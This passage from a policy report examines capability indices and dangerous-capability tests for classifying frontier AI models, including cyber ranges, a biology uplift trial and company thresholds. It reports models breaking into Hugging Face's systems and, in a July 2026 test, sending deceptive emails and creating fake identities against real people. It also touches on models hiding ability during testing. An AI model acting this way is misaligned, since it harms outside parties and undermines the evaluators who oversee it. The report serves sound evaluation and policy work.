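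The stability of the ranking was checked with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order and falls as pairs swap places. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.97, meaning 9 of the 528 pairs swapped. Doubling the noise gave 0.91, or 23 pairs. Removing any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and keeping only two benchmarks gave between 0.80 and 0.88. Even when the weights came from three randomly chosen models, tau averaged 0.81.

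The study concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That seems right for the ranking as a whole, but a legal threshold depends on the order of a few models near the line. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.942 and missed the threshold by 0.051, equivalent to about two percentage points on the mathematics test. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark moves the total by about 0.13 (one standard deviation). With the threshold fixed, Mistral Large would pass by chance about one time in three.

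The underlying data also have problems. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of its time, ranks 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, scores 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. That must be an error or one of the missing values that the researchers estimated statistically. They describe the table as a proof of concept with known failures, but mistakes like these affect the weights as well as the ranks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that PCA treats all variation as shared between benchmarks and makes no allowance for measurement error in individual benchmarks. Factor analysis, a related method, estimates a separate error for each benchmark.

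### Simpler and cheaper versions

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a version without the awkward scale. Each benchmark runs from 0 to 1, and the total is a weighted average, with weights that come from PCA or from the authority's own view of what matters. In the example PCA gives almost exactly a quarter each. GPT-4o then scores

(0.735 + 0.439 + 0.476 + 0.902) / 4 = 0.638,

and the plain average puts the same nine models at or above it as the full equation does. The simple version loses almost nothing here, and a company's lawyers could check it on a pocket calculator.

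The tiered version saves money on testing weak models. A developer first runs MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, and a model that scores below 65% is not tested further. The next tests are GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%. Only models that meet these minimums are given the remaining tests, including the expensive agent tasks. In the example, 19 of the 33 models would need only the first test.

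The first test therefore also acts as a filter, and it can miss models that need further assessment. DeepSeek-R1, with a score of 49.9%, would have been among the 19, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it again. A regulator could reduce that risk by comparing a surprisingly low score with the developer's own published results.

### Why one number might be enough

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced the idea that a few numbers can summarise many tests. They collected results on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in a similar way. Three principal components explained about 97% of the variation in the results, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. They interpreted the three components as general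 ability, reasoning and programming.

Researchers usually derive scaling laws by training a series of models of increasing size. Ruan and colleagues called theirs "observational" because they used existing models. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, and a compute threshold misses this difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that, on a large public leaderboard, the best achievable level of the first component rose clearly with compute, while the second and third stayed almost flat.

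A single factor still dominates in more recent data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, and the first factor explained 75% of the variation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The JRC method needs a score for every model on every test, or the missing scores have to be filled in. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this requirement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the index with Google DeepMind researchers and describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their original data had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

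They borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates an ability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

fits the known results as well as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should get 59% on the first and 72% on the second. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score has meaning only relative to those two.

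The index predicts METR's measurements of task length fairly well, although they are not part of its data. METR estimates the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data for comparison was 62%.

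The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, and according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic used its own version to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The main advantage for a regulator is being able to compare old and new models on one scale, even if no single test suits both. But flaws in the benchmarks carry over to the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even with the same questions.

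### General ability or many abilities

Models improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations: a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs success at unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which developers improve many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

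Much of the case for using an index to regulate risk depends on whether the link between a model's different abilities is deep or contingent. If it is deep, a model with a high index would also be good at dangerous tasks that nobody had tested. If it is contingent, a developer could train a model to be very good at breaking into computers while barely changing its index.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores behind its own index. The first component captured only about half the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but models tended to score high on it if they were relatively good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scores on this component belonged to Anthropic's models and the five lowest to OpenAI's. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Epoch's analyst took this as slight evidence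 for the contingent world, and mentioned developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence. A better test would be to find an unusual skill that no developer had trained for and see whether it rises with the index, but this is hard for outsiders because they don't know what the models were trained on.

Even a small second component can matter near a threshold. In the JRC table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same total, 1.78 and 1.83, yet DeepSeek-V3 leads by almost ten points in mathematics and Claude by more than five in programming. Adding up scores lets strength in one field make up for weakness in another. Publishing separate indices, such as those Epoch AI's *Overview* lists for software engineering and mathematics, is a partial remedy, but dangerous skills would need their own tests.

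### Saturated benchmarks

When the leading models all approach a benchmark's maximum score, the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measure it by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = gap / uncertainty.

On an invented benchmark of 400 questions, the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%. The researchers use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. The uncertainty in the gap between the two scores is √(0.94 × 0.06/20 + 0.90 × 0.10/20), or about 8.6 percentage points. Dividing the 4-point gap by this uncertainty gives an R of 0.47. Saturation is 0.80, on a scale where 1 means that the models are indistinguishable. If the fifth-best model scored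 74% instead, saturation would fall to 0.04.

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 showed saturation, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence is weak. Benchmarks put together by experts took longer to saturate.

Hobbhahn and colleagues define saturation more strictly, counting a benchmark as saturated only once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. A test that is no longer useful could therefore stay in the index for a long time, because errors in the answer key may keep every model below 99%. In such cases, Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the assumed maximum.

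The study's own set of benchmarks became outdated quickly. In May 2025, it already described HumanEval as possibly saturated. GPT-4o had scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, and by December 2025 Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, listed scores up to 93.8%. The equation also limits how high a model can score. Perfect marks on all four tests would give 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini was already at 3.11. Much better models must all fit between those two scores, and old reference models soon end up far below most new ones. The study therefore recommends reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

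Replacing benchmarks can also change the ranking of models that have not themselves changed. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report from the Turkish public broadcaster, follows an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Claude Fable 5.1 initially led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later, the company dropped GPQA-diamond as saturated and added new tests, and the scores became 57 and 55. Three days after that, it added tests of computer terminal work and office process automation, and both models scored 53. If a regulator had used Fable 5.1 as its reference model, GPT-6 Astra would have gone from below the threshold to level with it within a week.

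### What a comparison between models leaves out

The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, points out that PCA can detect an ability only if models differ in it, because an ability that all the models share or all lack produces no variation and so no component. Psychologists can use factor analysis to study human abilities because those abilities have a fairly stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months as developers release new ones. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models, while Ilić found one. The ADeLe Team attributes such differences to the changing models and the narrow choice of tests.

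A benchmark index can make it hard for a regulator to spot new dangers. An ability that first appears in one model out of 33 hardly affects the index's weights, even if it is the most important thing about that model. The index may already have included a benchmark for that ability, but the benchmark would have contributed almost nothing because every earlier model scored zero.

Even with item response theory, a model's score depends partly on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Fixing the scores of two models keeps the scale readable, but new results can still change every other model's score.

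### Rating the demands of tasks

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts by rating tasks rather than models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced the method, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. Its developers wrote a scoring guide for each of 18 abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model uses the guides to rate how much of each ability a task requires, and human reviewers checked a selection of its ratings. For example, finding one name in a long document might require a lot of attention but very little reasoning.

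The next step is to run a model on thousands of rated tasks and measure how often it succeeds at each level of demand. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that demand level 3 in quantitative reasoning, half of those at level 4 and 20% of those at level 5. Its ability in that area is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. For each level, the calculation leaves out tasks that make a higher demand on some other ability, because the model might have failed those for lack of that other ability. The result is a profile that lists the model's level in each ability.

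A profile can also predict performance on new tasks. For 15 models, the ADeLe Team measured how often the forecast gave a higher chance of success to a task the model would solve than to one it would fail. On kinds of task that the forecaster had not seen before, it did so between 73% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such forecasts would be useful to regulators, who care more about what a model will do in use than about how it answers test questions.

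Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ADeLe, build on its method in the JRC's study of how to tell whether a model is general-purpose. Legally, this question comes before whether a model is among the most advanced, but their reasoning applies to both. They reject plain averages of benchmark scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many marks a model can get by guessing. Instead, they propose assessing a model's level in each of four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

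Burden and colleagues would tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3. Unlike a PCA score, each level would then correspond to the share of people who can solve such a task. Checking high levels directly is impractical, because level 5 would require testing around 100,000 people to find one who succeeds. They suggest testing people on tasks of medium difficulty and extrapolating.

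Someone still has to combine the areas into a decision. They compare several rules, and an invented model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 shows how much the choice matters:

| Rule | Result | Passes a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 0.70 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | Barely |
| Harmonic mean | 0.30 | No |
| At least two areas above 0.5 | Three areas | Yes |

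The geometric and harmonic means penalise a model for weakness in any area, which suits a measure of generality. They are poorly suited to detecting danger, because a model that excels at chemistry but does badly at everything else may be dangerous and still score low. A regulator concerned with harm would do better to set a separate limit for each relevant ability.

ADeLe requires someone to choose the abilities in advance, and the 18 in the first version may not be the right ones, although the ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice matters little as long as the predictions are good. The first version dates from March 2025, and models have improved so much that its developers have called for help with a new one. If a model solves more than half of the hardest tasks, ADeLe can show only that the model's ability is above the top of the scale. ADeLe is also much harder than an average of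 four familiar tests to explain to a company that disagrees with the result.

### Best and dependable performance

All these indices summarise how often a model succeeds, but a steadily competent model can have the same average as a brilliant one with occasional lapses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure these lapses, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model gets credit for reliability only if it answers all four correctly on repeated tries.

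On a single try, the five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time if its errors are independent. Weaker models did far worse, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The results probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, since Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

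The figure a regulator needs depends on the harm. If a hospital relies on a model to read charts, occasional errors can be dangerous even when the model's average score is high. With deliberate misuse, even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can often try again and keep whatever works. If a model breaks into a computer network on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

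## Testing for specific dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, testers have a model attempt a harmful task, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a weapon, or a safe imitation of that task. This gives direct evidence of whether the model can do it, while a benchmark index gives only indirect evidence. Such a test costs more than averaging scores from four public benchmarks and covers only one kind of harm, so its usefulness depends heavily on choosing the right task.

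### From a harm to a test

Testers start from a threat model, a description of who might harm whom and by what steps. In its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI commits to writing a threat model for each area of risk, deriving measurable thresholds from it, and holding back any model that crosses them until there are sufficient safeguards.

The right test for a dangerous capability depends on how skilled the model's user already is. An intelligence service that employs experts would gain much less from a model than a competent but not brilliant criminal gang trying to extort money from a regional hospital by locking its computers, so testing for the risk it poses would require a different test.

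The testers then look for the step where a model would help most. The gang has to get into one of the hospital's computers, take control of the whole network from there, and finally lock the machines and collect a ransom. Suppose that its chances without AI are 50%, 5% and 60% (the numbers are invented). The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.50 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 1.5%.

The second step, taking control, is the one to test, because a model that raised the chance of success there from 5% to 50% would raise the total probability tenfold, from 1.5% to 15%. Making the first step certain would only double it, to 3%.

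To test the task itself, testers can use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model may attack freely. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, arrange simulated machines and their weaknesses into a chain of steps. One of their ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Testers can see how far a model gets along the chain, but a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range about the computers that run industrial machinery, because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems. AISI noted that the failure therefore showed little about the model's skill with the industrial systems.

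The pass level should also come from the threat model. A model that takes control of a network in only 20% of attempts would still quadruple the gang's overall chance, to 6%. Testers need enough attempts to notice such a model. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they need 14 attempts if the true rate is 20%, and 59 if it is 5%. They must also decide how much computation to allow for each attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and a low limit could make an able model look harmless. (Whether testers have brought out a model's full ability, or the model has concealed some of it, is a question about the reliability of tests.)

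Finally, someone has to decide what to do when a model passes the test. In the hospital case, the developer could train the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious accounts, and reserve the full ability for vetted security teams. It would also have to guard the model's weights, since a gang with a stolen copy could train it to stop refusing. Few of these options remain once the weights are public, so the test has to come before release.

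### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written capability thresholds for their own models. They cover different dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | High and Critical | One, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One |
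| Automated AI research | One | High and Critical | Two |
| Sabotage by the AI itself | One | Under study | Under study |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | None | One |

The last column follows the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic protects such a model with filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft. The higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches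 it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist with expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have.

The threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithms normally improve threefold each per year, for a combined 3 × 3 = 9 times, the doubled rate is 9 × 9 = 81 times a year. METR estimates roughly a doubling for Anthropic, which puts it right at the threshold. Crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review.

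Anthropic lists these plans next to a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For novel weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats. Earlier versions of the policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That is a real problem, but under the new policy Anthropic no longer commits to taking every measure it thinks necessary when a model crosses a threshold. It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead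 in highly capable models.

OpenAI uses two levels in each area, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model with High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also requires them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management decides.

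OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish given only a general goal. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for an upcoming model, Astra, and it has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

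The finding affected OpenAI's work before the model's release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects it with a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together, they made work on monitoring and containment more urgent at every stage of training. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The case shows why a threshold that applies only at release can come too late, since a model that can attack networks can do so while its developer is still testing it.

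When OpenAI adopted this framework in 2025, ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability and that the framework contained almost nothing about the tests themselves. Anthropic similarly concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from either company's definitions which result would count as a pass.

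Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching a level. Before a model that has reached a level can be released, it needs a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the levels on AI research, this requirement also applies to large-scale use within the company.

### The Zero Energy range

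Because OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened targets, a weakly defended range like The Last Ones cannot show whether a model meets it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder range, whose designers deliberately left no way to break in. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the range was solved the first time AISI used it.

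Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the research section and gave it no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

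The numbers of runs come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

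An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one more run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, since a model with a true rate below 78% would achieve that less than 5% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow, and a real attacker might also have to find particular files, copy them out and avoid being traced.

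The models' most important advantage came from a mistake in the router's settings, which let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach its protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. In the hospital example, this is like testing the gang's second step after someone has already completed the first. AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network in the next version.

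Other features of the range probably made it harder than a typical target. It had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that it may be more secure than many live networks. AISI regards the result as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could help a model do more. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That reading seems fair, since Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can take over an unmonitored network from within, though not of whether they could get in unnoticed.

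Tests by Irregular, a security company, give a less uniform picture. In its FrontierCyber tests, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which is closer to the first condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
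| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly the better attacker here too, but it failed every challenge at the top difficulty level. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an AI. A regulator that used a single pass mark would reach a different conclusion about GPT-6 Astra depending on which of these evaluators' results it used.

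AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, which was a sensible precaution. In July 2026, during other cybersecurity tests in which AISI had allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails.

Models with downloadable weights limit how much a company's own safeguards can achieve. Haigh cited AISI's finding that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If that is right, restrictions on Astra give hospitals and companies some months to repair their defences, but do not permanently keep the ability from attackers.

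### A trial with people

In Zero Energy the model does all the work, so testers can learn a great deal by letting it operate on a network without help. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work. Models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests could not show whether a beginner with a chatbot would do better in the laboratory than a beginner with a search engine.

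Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that question with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, roughly the kind of user described in Anthropic's lower weapons threshold. The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

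The tasks represented the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence and used a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed all three core stages: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four of the five tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

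So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI might therefore have given no help, or enough to be worrying, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

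Unlike this trial, a benchmark has no control group, so a model's score of 90% on laboratory questions does not measure how much of the model's help a person could have found on the internet. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Handling cells may be easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

A trial also captures users' mistakes. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask. In the DNA task, the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials, and novices had little basis for noticing. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Those who used the models more were not measurably more successful at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while people without access became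 more convinced that it would have helped them.

These findings would not justify ignoring the risk. The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain dangerous materials or equip a laboratory. But a determined person could practise for longer or use specialised biological software. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case. The models tested are also out of date. Two new ones came out during the eight-week trial, and the companies had released even newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

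A regulator could run such a trial occasionally, though not before every release, to learn how far high test scores overstate the help that people actually get, and use the result to interpret cheaper tests. The correction would differ by field. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, but a model that can complete most of an attack by itself gives the user fewer chances to make mistakes.

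### A secret test in US policy

A legal definition based on capability has to meet a higher standard than a company policy, because someone has to apply it to developers who may disagree. The AI Act compares a model's capabilities with those of its most advanced competitors, while US federal policy now relies on a measured level of capability in one field, cybersecurity.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies and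 give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The definition is therefore more closely tied to harm than a count of training operations is, but it is narrow. It would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. Thirty days is long enough to repeat something like Zero Energy many times, but too short for an eight-week trial with people.

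The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the threshold is classified and that developers and researchers learn of it only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework itself, but an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

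There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Published questions can leak into training data, and a developer who knew them could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Realistic hacking tasks may contain methods that criminals could copy, and they might show foreign governments which kinds of attack the NSA considers difficult. These reasons apply mainly to the tasks and perhaps to the exact threshold. They are much weaker reasons to hide which types of model the framework covers, who reviews them, or how a developer can question the result.

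Smaller developers object to being left out of discussions of the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials, appear to fall outside it. Their makers would avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

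Other critics disagree about the remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to give the work to a civilian-led body, wants oversight that people can see and question.

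Because the framework is voluntary, a wrong classification harms a developer less than it would under the AI Act. A developer who knew the test could repeat it and point out a mistake like the router setting in Zero Energy. AISI published that mistake, so readers could discount the result. If the NSA's range had a similar fault, the companies might never learn of it.

### Banning a list of traits

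The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would list the dangerous abilities in a public statute, whereas the June order leaves a security agency to measure one kind of ability in private. The consequences would also be far more severe, since any system that met the bill's criteria would be illegal.

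The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. A ban based on a list of traits is open to this objection because most abilities come in degrees. Suppose a law banned any model able to break into computer networks without human help (a hypothetical wording, not the bill's). GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all twelve attempts, but with its safeguards off, nobody watching and a head start inside the network. A court would have to decide whether those conditions count, and an older model that could break into only the most neglected networks might be illegal too. Naming the test, the conditions and the pass level in the law would settle such disputes, but the wording would need frequent revision and would give developers something to train against.

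Supporters of a ban could answer that covering some present systems is not a mistake, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development. The objection matters mainly to people who think current models should remain legal. They would need to show what separates current systems from forbidden ones, and for most of the relevant abilities nobody has yet built a test that could do this.

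## Estimating risk from behaviour, likelihood and severity

A model that can break into a hospital's network does no harm if it always refuses to, if nobody with access to it wants to attack a hospital, or if the hospital's defences hold. Capability tests don't measure these factors. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers systemic risk, lists many such factors. Alongside 14 capabilities, it names ten propensities, or things a model may tend to do, such as deceiving people, ignoring the law or resisting changes to its goals. It also lists circumstances that affect risk, including how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards, how many people might misuse it and with what means and motives, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

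A regulator can account for these factors by testing how a model behaves, or by estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. Both approaches assess harm more directly than a capability test does, but they rely on weaker evidence.

### The dual trigger

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues for using safety benchmarks to decide which models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. These are standard tests of how a model behaves, such as how often it gives harmful help. Vanschoren, who also worked on the Joint Research Centre's capability index, argues that a model can score below the leaders on general ability and still readily help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The proposed "dual trigger" would therefore classify models on a combination of high general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies.

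The word "combination" leaves unclear whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. If it had to meet both, a very capable model that refused nearly all harmful requests would fall outside the class, although the Commission does not generally accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from it. If either condition were enough, a small chatbot that insults people could be subject to the same rules as GPT-6 Astra. Vanschoren's concern about weaker but dangerous models suggests that harmful behaviour should sometimes be enough by itself, at least when the possible harm is severe.

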